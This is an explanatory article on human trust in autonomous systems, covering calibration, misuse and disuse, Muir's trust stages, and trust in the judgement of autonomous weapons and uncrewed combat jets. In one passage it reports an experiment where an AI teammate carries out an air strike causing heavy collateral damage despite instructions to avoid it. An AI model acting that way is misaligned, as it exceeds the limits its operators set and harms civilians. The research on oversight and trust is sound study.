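# Human trust in autonomous systems: dependable behaviour and trust in judgement

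## What does it mean to trust an autonomous system?

Trust in autonomous systems is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers ask when people let a machine act for them, whether that trust is justified, and what goes wrong when people trust a machine more or less than they should. Much of the evidence comes from autopilots and industrial control rooms. The same questions now arise for self-driving cars, AI agents and uncrewed military aircraft.

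### A turn and a target

Suppose a fighter pilot is flying with an uncrewed jet a few miles off her wing. She orders it onto a new heading. It banks, keeps its distance from her aircraft and rolls out on that heading, as it has on every flight so far. A few minutes later, the jet sends her a message reporting that its software has classified a vehicle beside a road as a mobile missile launcher and requesting her approval to attack it.

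The scene is invented, but its first half is close to current practice. In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a crewed US fighter, took control of a YFQ-44A in flight (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The YFQ-44A is a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies with a crewed one and takes orders from it. The pilot gave it "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The US Air Force is also planning for the second half. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, told a conference in December 2026 that data from many sensors would have to reach "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*).

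Suppose a pilot orders an uncrewed jet to turn to a new heading, and the jet later proposes a strike on a vehicle by the road that it has identified as a launcher. She can check a manoeuvre like the turn within seconds by comparing the heading the jet flew with the one she ordered. The proposed strike is a judgement, and whether it is right depends on whether the vehicle is a launcher, who is standing near it, and whether her commander would want it destroyed today. She can't see any of this from her cockpit, and she may learn the answer only after the strike, or never. A hundred good turns are therefore good evidence that the jet will fly the next turn correctly, but almost no evidence that it is right about the vehicle.

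The distinction is slightly blurred, because a record could support part of the proposal as well. The pilot would have such a record if testers had run the recognition software on thousands of images of launchers in this terrain and this light. But no such record would show whether an attack is sensible now. Trust in behaviour is confidence based on a record in known conditions, while trust in judgement is confidence that an agent will choose sensibly in untried conditions, because one understands why it acts.

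### From belief to behaviour

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review that set out to reconcile the field's conflicting findings, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Both conditions are necessary. If a pilot knew for certain what a jet would do, or if nothing depended on it, there would be no need for trust.

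Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See define it as an attitude because workload and self-confidence also affect whether people use a machine, and anyone who defines trust as the act of handing over control will mistake those effects for trust. They use "reliance" for the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice.

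Trustworthiness is how far a system merits trust for a given task under given conditions, regardless of what anyone thinks of the system. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review of research on military teams of people and machines, quotes the Center for Naval Analyses as saying that trust "is not an innate trait of the system". The review's own definition of trust covers confidence in a system's conclusions as well as in its performance of tasks, so it applies both to a target the system proposes and to a turn it makes.

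Lee and See connect trust with reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, which starts with beliefs. The pilot believes that the jet has flown every turn as ordered, and perhaps she has heard that another squadron had trouble with its target recognition. Such beliefs, which can come from her own flights or from gossip, shape her attitude towards the jet, and that attitude is trust. It is partly a feeling, so she may be uneasy about the jet without being able to say why. The attitude shapes an intention, such as to approve the next proposal that looks plausible, which she may or may not act on.

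The chain helps show why operators may not use an automatic system even when they trust it. An operator may intend to use the system but have no time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. For example, if a pilot has to outline a search area on a screen before the jet can search it, she will probably look for herself when she is busy.

Self-confidence matters as well, because people compare the machine with themselves. A pilot can think the jet identifies targets well and still think she does it better. Lee and See describe a 1994 experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators tended to choose manual control when they were sure of their own skill and had little trust in the automatic controller, and tended to use the controller when they were unsure of themselves. The comparison can be biased against the machine. Liu, Fuld and Wickens found in 1993 that people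 had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. These attitudes correspond to two behaviours, misuse and disuse, terms that Lee and See take from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse means relying on automation when one should not, usually because some assumption behind it has failed unnoticed. Disuse means neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped.

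The standard example of overtrust is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, and it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship ran aground off Nantucket the following night, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

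The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains how the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours. The GPS receiver had chirped for one second and then shown two short codes on a display about three inches high. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate. Once the GPS had switched modes, both figures came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected one and didn't confirm it by eye, because he concluded from the displays that he had no need to. It was probably a different buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master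 that he had.

The NTSB said the officers may have believed that a GPS which had worked for three and a half years made a second source of position unnecessary. That belief would be overtrust, and the misuse was acting on it by not regularly checking the GPS against the Loran-C, an independent radio navigation receiver that was working on the same bridge. The board also blamed the design of the bridge system and the owner's training. In its letter to the cruise line, *Safety Recommendation* (1997), it noted that the second officer had learned the equipment from manuals and routine watches, and so had probably seen very few malfunctions.

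Misuse can happen much faster than that. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off near Detroit with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. The crew had apparently relied on a warning system to alert them instead of checking for themselves.

Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, gives an example of distrust in a data analyst at a large bank, whom she calls Linda Winthrop. Winthrop depended on a computer system for most of her information but had little or no trust in it. She kept parallel records and reworked most of its calculations by hand, so a report took her almost twice as long as it should have. Her doubts had some basis, since the system sometimes garbled or lost her data, but she doubted its arithmetic even when it was running smoothly. Her doubt about the arithmetic counts as distrust in the strict sense only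 if the arithmetic was sound. She still used the system every day, which is a reason not to infer trust from use.

Zuboff's fieldwork at another bank gives an example of disuse. The bank installed a program to do routine credit calculations, but after six months none of its twenty analysts had ever used it. Lee and See give a similar example of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Such refusals may not always come from distrust. The bank's analysts thought the calculations were their job (one asked, "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?"), and they don't seem to have expected the program to get them wrong.

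False alarms are a more ordinary cause. Parasuraman and Riley note that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose the jet's software flags 99 percent of real launchers and only 5 percent of other vehicles, and that one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher. Among a thousand vehicles, it will flag the launcher and about fifty harmless vehicles, so roughly one alert in fifty will be correct. A pilot who learns to ignore these alerts is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will also ignore the real one.

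### Calibration, resolution and specificity

If too much trust and too little both do harm, the aim can't be to maximise trust. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) apply this to the scoring of a trust questionnaire by treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. That answer is a reasonable prompt to look closer, but it can't establish overtrust by itself, because overtrust also depends on what the system can do.

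Lee and See describe the relation between trust and capability with three properties. The first is calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it. The graph requires a common scale for trust and capability, which is easier to set for turns than for choices of target.

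Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the jet identifies launchers correctly nine times in ten over open desert and six in ten near a town, and that the pilot flies over each equally often. If she gives every proposal a 75 percent chance of being right, her trust is calibrated on average but has no resolution. She will doubt the jet too much in the desert and too little near the town, where a mistake is likely to do more harm.

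Specificity describes what a person's trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode on its own merits. With low functional specificity, she trusts "the jet" as a whole, so its clean turns make her trust its choice of targets too, though they are no evidence that it chooses targets well. Lee and See add temporal specificity, meaning that trust follows capability from moment to moment. If dust blows across the road and blinds the jet's camera, the pilot's trust in its proposals ought to fall right then, not after the debriefing. The trust of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had almost no temporal specificity, because it was based on three and a half years of good performance and did not change when the cable came loose.

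### Automation, autonomy and advice

Lee and See use "automation" for any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This definition covers everything the jet does, but it does not capture some differences that matter for trust.

The autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* correctly followed fixed rules as the ship drifted off course, but those rules were wrong for a ship without satellite data. An operator of this kind of automation can, at least in principle, learn the rules and the conditions under which they fail. An autonomous system selects its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and if it has learned from data, there may be no list of rules to study. Konaev and colleagues describe the Pentagon's hope for machines that generalise from learned experience to new situations, and they warn that this ability makes it harder to ensure appropriate trust.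 They also noted in 2021 that researchers had studied trust in autonomous systems notably less than trust in automation. Much of what follows therefore relies on findings about simpler machines, which may not hold for autonomous systems.

Advice differs from both, because nothing happens until a person accepts it. When the pilot approves the target the software picked, she and the software have made the decision together. Advice also makes it easier to form a sound opinion of a system. Lee and See point out that people can watch an aid that cues targets without relying on it, but can see how an automatic pump controller performs only by switching it on. On training flights, the pilot could compare a season of proposals with what she sees for herself before she approves one in earnest.

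Some systems call on a person to act, as the target proposal does, while others indicate by their silence that nothing is wrong, like the alarm on the *Royal Majesty*. Meyer, in a 2001 study that Lee and See cite, found that people are more cautious with the first kind. The jet's software does both, so the pilot may examine every proposal and still take an empty display to mean that there is nothing dangerous on the road.

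## How does consistent behaviour build trust, and how do failures change it?

The best-known account of how people come to trust machines was first developed to describe couples. *Trust in close relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) divides trust between partners into three components and proposes that they develop in order. The first is predictability, which concerns particular acts. A woman expects her partner to ring when he says he will, because he has often done so before. Next comes dependability, which concerns the partner himself. After he has kept promises that would have been easy to break, she decides that he is reliable and stops keeping count. The last is faith, which goes beyond what he has already done. She feels sure he would look after her if she fell seriously ill, although he has never had to.

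The evidence for this order was weak from the start. The three researchers surveyed established couples, and the answers fell into the components they had described, but such a survey can't show which component came first. Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the study "seriously under-powered" and notes that there is still little research on how trust develops. He and Miller did publish one later study, in 2004, using two years of data on couples. How people interpreted a conflict explained changes in trust better than what happened in it. Trust tended to grow when people credited their partner with good motives even after what they saw as bad behaviour.

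In 1994, the human factors researcher Bonnie Muir applied the three components to machines, in the same order. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020; not the Lee of Lee and See) describes Muir's version. Predictability is the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation, dependability is the extent to which an operator can rely on the machine as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will do well in future situations for which there is no evidence yet. On this account, a pilot whose jet flies every turn as ordered first expects the next turn to be right, then comes to see the jet as reliable overall, and finally expects it to manage in weather it has never flown in.

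Muir combined this with the sociologist Bernard Barber's work on what people expect of one another. In his account, people expect the natural and social order to persist, others to be competent in their roles, and others to meet their responsibilities, which can mean putting someone else's interests first. The table paraphrases Muir's combinations for competence and responsibility.

| | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
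|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | It behaves predictably | It is dependable by nature | It will go on being dependable |
| Responsibility | It consistently behaves responsibly | It is responsible by nature | It will go on being responsible |

The bottom row is hard to apply to a machine, which has no interests of its own to set aside. In the questionnaire that Jieun Lee adapted from Muir's experiments, the responsibility items cover how well a pump performs the task it was designed for and how well it keeps the volume of milk steady. Those are close to questions about competence, and in Lee's first experiment people's answers to the responsibility and competence items correlated at 0.79. Barber's idea of a duty to another person was mostly missing from the model by the time anyone tested it.

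### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, reported two experiments with the pump of a simulated milk plant. According to Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the simulation, the pump drew raw milk from a vat and sent it through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C counted as pasteurised, hotter milk burned and went to waste, and cooler milk went back to the vat. Operators controlled the heating by hand, but they could either set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

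The experimenters then gave the pump faults. It could deliver the flow it was set to, miss by a constant amount, or miss at random. Its display could be accurate or wrong in either of the same two ways. After each run, the operators rated how much they trusted the pump and how predictable, dependable and competent it seemed.

Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Someone who notices a display giving a wrong reading has some reason to wonder what else is wrong. If the display is also her main way of checking the flow, she has lost part of her evidence that the pump works.

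Distrust spread between functions of the same component but not to an independent component in the same plant, so the operators' trust was somewhat specific to the component. When they trusted the automation, they used it more and monitored it less. This complicates any account in which trust grows from observation, because an operator who trusts the pump collects less of the evidence that might change her mind.

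Muir and Moray expected trust to depend first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. To test this, they took ratings at different points in the operators' experience and used regression to find which component best predicted overall trust at each point. They found the reverse order, in which faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability and finally predictability.

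The data are too weak to establish that beginners start with a guess about what the machine can do, because they have no record to go on, and replace it with observation as they learn. That explanation would fit the result. But Jieun Lee reports that there were six operators, and with so few people and three overlapping ratings, one person's answers could change which component ranks first. The method also compares operators with one another at a single moment, so it can show that those with more faith in the pump trusted it more, but not that their faith caused the trust. Muir and Moray report that, with a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience, so there is little development for a theory of stages to explain.

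### The replications

Jieun Lee ran the plant again with 12 male students at a Japanese university. Three let the vat run empty and crashed the plant, which left nine to analyse. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points Lee examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to the main experiment. After that first use, it accounted for 90 percent of the variation in trust between operators, compared with 45 percent for faith and 42 percent for predictability.

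In a second replication, Lee recruited 12 engineering students and analysed data from ten. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust, except at the end of training, when faith was. Lee also tested 56 drivers aged 19 to 75 in a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself. Dependability was the best predictor at nearly every stage, but among drivers who had received less information about the system, faith was the best predictor after the practice drive. Lee's summary that dependability was consistently the best predictor is therefore true of the first experiment and approximately true of the other two.

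Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, describe two more pasteuriser experiments in which dependability was the best early predictor of trust, and predictability and faith also became predictors later. These experiments shouldn't count as fully separate support, because Jieun Lee co-wrote the paper and, according to the thesis, its results for the engineering students draw partly on that work.

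Dependability may also be the most closely linked to overall trust for a simpler reason, which is that the two questions are so similar. Operators were asked how far they could "count on the pump to do its job" and how far they trusted the pump, and most people would hear these as nearly the same question. The predictability item is about the pump's behaviour from moment to moment, and the faith item is about whether it will cope with other conditions in future, so answers to both have more room to differ from answers about trust. In the thesis on the driving study, the dependability and faith questions have identical wording. This may be a slip in the write-up, since the drivers' answers to the two were not identical, but it makes the few results in which faith was most closely linked to trust hard to interpret.

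The experiments also differed in other ways. Muir and Moray's operators used the automatic pump about 12 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent in Lee's first replication and 27 percent in the second. Lee suggests this is because automation was more familiar by 2018. The original study also paid a bonus, which the first replication did not, and the operators came from different countries. Any of these differences could have affected the results, but samples of six, nine and ten are too small to separate their effects.

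The evidence doesn't support a fixed order of stages, because Muir's own experiment did not show the order she predicted and the replications did not show the order she found. The distinctions between the components are still useful, because a person can find a machine predictable without expecting it to cope with anything new. The finding about harmless errors was partly replicated. In Lee's first replication, average trust was 83 out of 100 when the pump's display was accurate and 75 when it had random errors. Faults in the pump's actual flow had no clear effect on overall trust, although a constant error in the flow reduced the amount of good milk. The operators seem to have reacted more to the errors they could see on the screen than to the ones that reduced output.

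### One failure after twenty successes

How much should a failure matter? An idealised observer gives something to compare people with. Suppose a pilot knows nothing about a new jet and treats every possible success rate, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Suppose also that each turn succeeds or fails independently and that the true rate never changes. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the success rate she should expect is

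(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated probability that a system will succeed on its next turn is (successes + 1)/(turns + 2). Before the first turn, the estimate is 1/2. After 20 successes in 20 turns, it is 21/22, or 95.5 percent. If the next turn fails, it drops to 21/23, or 91.3 percent.

The failure lowers her estimate by 4.2 percentage points, whereas another success would have raised it by only 0.2. She would need 21 further clean turns to get back to 95.5 percent. Once the record is good, even an unbiased observer reacts more strongly to a failure than to a success, because the failure is much more surprising. People often describe trust in machines as quick to lose and slow to gain, and they sometimes treat this as a bias, but whether someone has overreacted depends on how lopsided the reaction is.

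Twenty turns without a failure are also weak evidence that the jet is reliable. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.14. At 95 percent confidence, a perfect record over 20 turns is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent. Bringing that limit below 1 percent takes 299 turns without a failure. These limits apply only to turns like those she has seen, so if every one took place in calm air, they don't cover turns in a storm.

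Real people's reactions need a more flexible description. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, propose a model with separate equations for good and bad performance, and they fitted it to data from 51 people supervising a simulated team of search robots. Leaving out a term for the surroundings, the simplest version has the form

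trust after = *α* × trust before + *γ* × performance

when performance is below a threshold, and the same form with different constants, *β* and *δ*, when performance is at or above it. Because the two sets of constants can differ, the model can represent someone who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly, someone who does the opposite, or someone whose gains and losses match.

Each new turn changes the idealised pilot's estimate less than the one before, because it joins a longer record. In the Williams model the constants don't shrink with experience, so a failure on the thousandth trial can lower trust as much as one on the tenth. The model's approach discards good evidence if the system never changes, but it is sensible if the system may have changed, as the GPS on the *Royal Majesty* had.

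### Consistently wrong

The idealised pilot counts successes, so she must be able to recognise one. Consistency is easier to recognise, because she can see that the jet always does the same thing in the same situation even if she doesn't know whether it is the right thing to do. Predictability, as Muir defined it, requires only this consistency.

Reliability, in the sense that matters for trustworthiness, requires a machine to do its job, and a machine can behave consistently without doing so. One of Lee's faulty pumps always delivered 10 percent more than the operator requested. Another varied randomly around the requested flow, with a standard deviation of 2 percent, so it was inconsistent but usually close. Operators did worse with the consistent pump, scoring about 91 compared with 95 for the erratic one. This isn't a fair test of consistency against randomness, because the constant error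 was also much larger, but it shows that a consistent machine can be the worse one.

The advantage of a constant error is that an operator who has found it can get the right flow by asking for about 9 percent less than she wants. Finding it is hard, though. Nine of Lee's twelve operators realised that something was wrong with some of the pumps but couldn't say whether the fault was in the flow or the display.

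The questionnaire blurs the distinction. Its item for "reliability over time" is whether the pump responds similarly in similar circumstances. The pump that is always 10 percent out would pass, and so would a jet whose software labels every crane lorry as a missile launcher. If nobody tells the pilot what the vehicles turned out to be, the software's consistent labels may raise her trust with each flight.

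### Early failures, late failures and recovery

The timing of a failure affects the idealised observer's estimate only temporarily. A failure on the first turn lowers her expected success rate from 50 percent to 33 percent, while a failure after 20 successes lowers it by 4.2 points. But if 20 successes follow the early failure, she ends at 21/23, the same figure as if the failure had come last. This arithmetic therefore can't explain cases where an early failure does lasting extra damage.

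Jieun Lee cites a 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues in which errors early in the interaction reduced both trust and use of an automated aid. The loss of use may help to explain why a bad start can last. An operator who switches off an automatic controller after its first mistake never sees the successes that would have changed her opinion. Someone who meets the same mistake after a good month is more likely to leave it on. (Early accuracy matters in trials with pilots too, which come later.)

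Lee and Moray studied how trust recovers in 1992, using the same kind of milk plant. By Jieun Lee's account, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then began to recover while the fault continued, but did not return to its former level. The operators had probably learned to work around the fault. John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, adds that the effects of both brief and continuing faults were spread over several trials. Unlike the idealised observer's trust, which drops all at once, the operators' trust changed gradually, so a rating taken straight after a fault could miss part of its effect.

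Trust has recovered more fully in driving simulators. In a 2019 experiment by Kraus and colleagues, a self-driving car malfunctioned halfway through a motorway journey, signalled, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. The average trust of the 16 drivers who experienced this fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, then returned to 5.7 after one more successful overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the main drive, their trust did not differ significantly from that of drivers whose car had never malfunctioned.

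That recovery is faster than the counting rule would allow, since the idealised pilot needs about as many clean trials after a failure as she had before it. The comparison is loose, because a trust rating isn't an estimated success rate. The drivers might also have taken the malfunction lightly, with good reason, because they had already met one in practice and the car had dealt with it safely. Some may have concluded that they could trust the car to fail safely.

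Jieun Lee's driving study gave a similar result. On the third of four drives, the car handed control back to the driver with five seconds' notice, because of either sudden fog or a system malfunction on a bend. Average trust fell by a statistically insignificant amount, then rose from 61.5 to 67.8 out of 100 after a faultless fourth drive. Trust fell and then recovered in 32 of the 56 drivers. Lee had predicted that trust would recover after fog but not after a malfunction, but it recovered after both.

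These experiments don't establish that trust in cars is more resilient than trust in pumps, because the failures also differed. The driving failures were single, harmless events in a simulator where nobody could be hurt, while the faults in the milk plant could last and affected the score the operators were trying to raise. None of the experiments varied how long a fault lasted and how much harm it did while keeping everything else the same.

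### Warnings, apologies and forgiveness

A run of good performance can restore trust. Designers have also tried giving people information about the system, and the timing seems to matter. Kraus and colleagues ran a second experiment with 47 drivers, some of whom learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and practised with one. When the malfunction came, the informed drivers' trust did not fall significantly, but the uninformed drivers' trust did. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so a small fall could have gone unnoticed. Jieun Lee cites 2018 work by Körber and colleagues as evidence that explaining a failure afterwards does little for trust compared with describing the system in advance.

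A warning also works on the idealised observer. If the pilot knows that the jet's camera fails in dust, she learns almost nothing new when it does, and she has no reason to lower her estimate for clear air. However, Beggiato and Krems found in 2013 that telling drivers about critical situations in advance lowered their initial trust. If those situations are real, the lower trust is better calibrated, even though a manufacturer might see it as a loss.

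An apology can make people more willing to rely on a machine, even though it contains no information about how often the machine will fail. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested this in 2015 with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. A robot first guided people badly and later offered to lead them out in an emergency. An apology, or a promise to do better, made people more willing to follow if it came when they had to decide whether to trust the robot again, but not if it came straight after the mistake. This is a little worrying, because the robot's guidance had not improved and people had no new reason to rely on it.

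Experiments on forecasting suggest that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. One possible reason is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Jieun Lee cites a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected near-perfection could stop using an aid once they saw it err.

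Rempel's work on couples suggests another reason. In one laboratory study, 82 couples discussed a difficult issue, and some of them first recalled a time their partner had let them down. Among the most trusting couples, those who had recalled a disappointment reacted most positively to the discussion. They could fit a bad episode into a good opinion of their partner, partly because they had views about why their partner had acted that way. A forecasting formula has no good intentions to credit, so people cannot interpret its errors in the same way.

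But people do not always judge a machine's errors harshly. The drivers in Kraus's experiment trusted their car again within one manoeuvre. They only had to rate the car they were sitting in, whereas people in the forecasting experiments had to choose between an algorithm and a human, often themselves, and the choice affected their pay. A pilot who has seen her jet misidentify a vehicle is in a position more like the forecasters', because she can always decide to look for herself.

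## How does trust in behaviour differ from trust in a teammate's judgement?

Like the most trusting of Rempel's couples, soldiers have views about why their comrades act as they do. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2018), Roff and Danks argue that soldiers have no good way to form such views about a machine, and that this limits how far they can trust one. Roff studies autonomous weapons, and Danks is a philosopher and psychologist.

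### Knowing what and knowing why

Roff and Danks distinguish trust in behaviour, which they call thin trust and which rests on knowing what trustees will do, from trust in judgement, which they call thick trust and which rests on knowing why they will do it. Danks (2017) illustrates the difference in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*. He trusts his computer because he knows how it will behave, including when it will break down. He trusts his wife, even though she sometimes surprises him, because he understands her beliefs, values and personality.

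With most equipment, people only need to trust how it behaves. A soldier wants her rifle to fire when she pulls the trigger, and the explanation for why it fires is purely mechanical. She also needs to trust the judgement of the soldier beside her, because battles change quickly and training cannot cover every situation. She can trust a teammate in this way because people have reasons for what they do.

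An autonomous weapon fits neither description. Roff and Danks describe one that finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator stepping in, responds when the situation changes, and plans beyond its immediate task. It can do something new even in a familiar place, so its behaviour is hard to predict. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. He wouldn't know in advance how it would move through the room or whom it would treat as hostile.

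Soldiers could cope with this if they knew why the weapon acts as it does. But people work out each other's reasons by assuming that others think roughly as they do, and that assumption fails for a machine. Danks gives the example of a ball rolling into the road. Most drivers slow down, because a child may be running after it. A self-driving car might detect only an obstacle and swerve round it without slowing. A passenger who had watched the car drive well for months could easily assume that it allowed for children.

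Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy paradoxically leads to less trust, at least for near-future weapons under current training and doctrine. This is best read as a claim about what soldiers have good grounds to believe. People often trust things they don't understand, so soldiers may still trust a more autonomous weapon.

The step from autonomy to unpredictability is the easiest to dispute, as one of Danks's own examples shows. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won its second game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that, in Danks's view, no human would have made. People had good reason to expect AlphaGo to play well without predicting that move, because it had already won the first game. Similarly, a pilot could trust a jet to search an area if it took a different route every time and never missed anything. A record of results can support trust even when the methods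 are surprising, provided that someone can score the results and the next task resembles the earlier ones. Danks's argument is therefore stronger for choosing targets than for planning routes, since the choice of a target beside a road often meets neither condition, while Go meets both.

Roff and Danks also separate a weapon's ability to plan from its ability to learn. If a jet makes new plans from fixed priorities, a pilot can study the priorities even though she can't predict the plans. If the jet keeps learning in service, what she found out earlier may no longer be true.

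### Handlers, shared training and procurement

Roff and Danks suggest three ways to give soldiers better grounds for trust, and think an army may need all of them. One is to give each weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with dogs. The handler would learn how the machine behaves, and the rest of the unit would trust the handler. The comparison is imperfect because nothing changes a dog as abruptly as a software update can change a machine.

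Another approach is to train the weapon with its whole unit, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. GovExec (2020) described a version in which soldiers help to teach their AI teammates in simulation before serving with them. The work it reported found only "the potential for better trust", but the mechanism is plausible, because a soldier who has corrected a system's mistakes knows something about what it learned and from which examples. She may also overrate the system because she helped to teach it.

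The last remedy is to change how armies develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. Pilots who first use a jet after its priorities have been set can only adapt to those priorities.

A training card for British defence projects, *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, attributes a different list to Roff and Danks: better training, transparent design and continuous evaluation. It links all three to the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI. Continuous evaluation would help with a system that changes in service, but it mainly extends the record of what the system does. It adds to trust in judgement only if evaluators look for the reasons behind the results.

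In 2021, there was little evidence for choosing between these remedies. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) found that trust among the armed forces was underdeveloped, that research on it was scarce, and that closing the gap would take long and consistent engagement.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Organisational researchers divide the grounds for trust differently. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a model proposed by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, in which people trust someone because of three characteristics. Ability is the skill to act effectively in some domain, benevolence is a willingness to act in the truster's interest, and integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. A later meta-analysis of 132 studies supported the model, although the three characteristics explain only about half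 of the variation in trust between people.

A record of smooth manoeuvres gives the pilot good evidence of the jet's ability, but only its ability to fly. It also gives her some evidence of integrity. If the jet has kept its ordered distance from her on every flight, she has reason to expect it to keep to that rule, but she has no evidence about which principles govern its choice of targets or whether she would accept them. The record gives her almost no evidence of benevolence. Avoiding a collision does protect her, but the jet would fly the same way if its designers had cared only about the cost of the jet.

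Cases in which the machine could have acted differently would provide better evidence of its benevolence. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, imagine a rescue robot that finds a victim, says it wants to help, and then drives past because it has no authority to leave its programmed route. They also cite their own experiment, in which a robot's statements of good intent helped most when it had the most freedom to act on them. Designers who give a jet discretion would let the pilot learn its priorities from its choices, but they would also make the jet harder to predict.

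People nevertheless form opinions about a machine's intentions. Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2019) asked people to identify suspected insurgents using an automated aid. The more human the aid seemed, the more people trusted it, with a correlation of 0.36. Ratings of the aid's ability explained part of this link, and an average of its benevolence and integrity ratings explained another part. That average explained more of the link when the aid was less reliable. This may be because people rely more on their impression of a machine's character when its performance gives them less reason to trust it.

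That impression may have little to do with how the machine works. *Trusting Robocop* (2019) adapted questions about people to a robot, asking participants how far they agreed that it was "very concerned about others' welfare" and whether they liked its values. People can answer such questions about a robot that has no concern for anyone. A high score therefore describes how the robot seems to people, and a designer could raise it by giving the robot a friendlier voice.

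People's impression of a teammate's judgement still matters when something goes wrong. Lyons and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a robot departed from an operator's plan. Trust fell, but it fell much less when the robot explained what it had observed, and people who got that explanation didn't lower their opinion of its ability at all. In an experiment by Schelble and colleagues, an AI teammate carried out an air strike that caused a great deal of collateral damage, although the team had instructions to avoid it. Neither an apology nor a denial repaired trust. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but an observer can accept a sensible reason for leaving a plan, while an apology for the air strike gives her no reason to think that the AI will weigh civilian lives differently next time.

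### Can a machine betray anyone?

Roff and Danks assume that a person could trust a machine if she understood it well enough. Many philosophers would disagree. They use "reliance" more broadly than Lee and See do, to mean planning on something happening. A person relies on a chair to hold her and on the weather to stay mild, and most philosophers would say that she trusts neither. They regard trust as reliance plus something else, and disagree about what that is.

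The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* traces an influential answer to Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that fails may annoy its owner but doesn't betray her, whereas she may well feel betrayed if a friend who promised to wake her doesn't bother. Baier argues that she feels this way because she was relying on her friend's goodwill. Critics reply that people often trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and that a con artist relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

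Katherine Hawley's account of trust replaces goodwill with commitment. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who eats the leftovers every day relies on the colleague, but has no right to feel betrayed when there are none. If the two have planned to eat together and the colleague knows that the other is counting on it, the colleague owes an apology when there is no food to share, because they have a commitment whatever their motives are.

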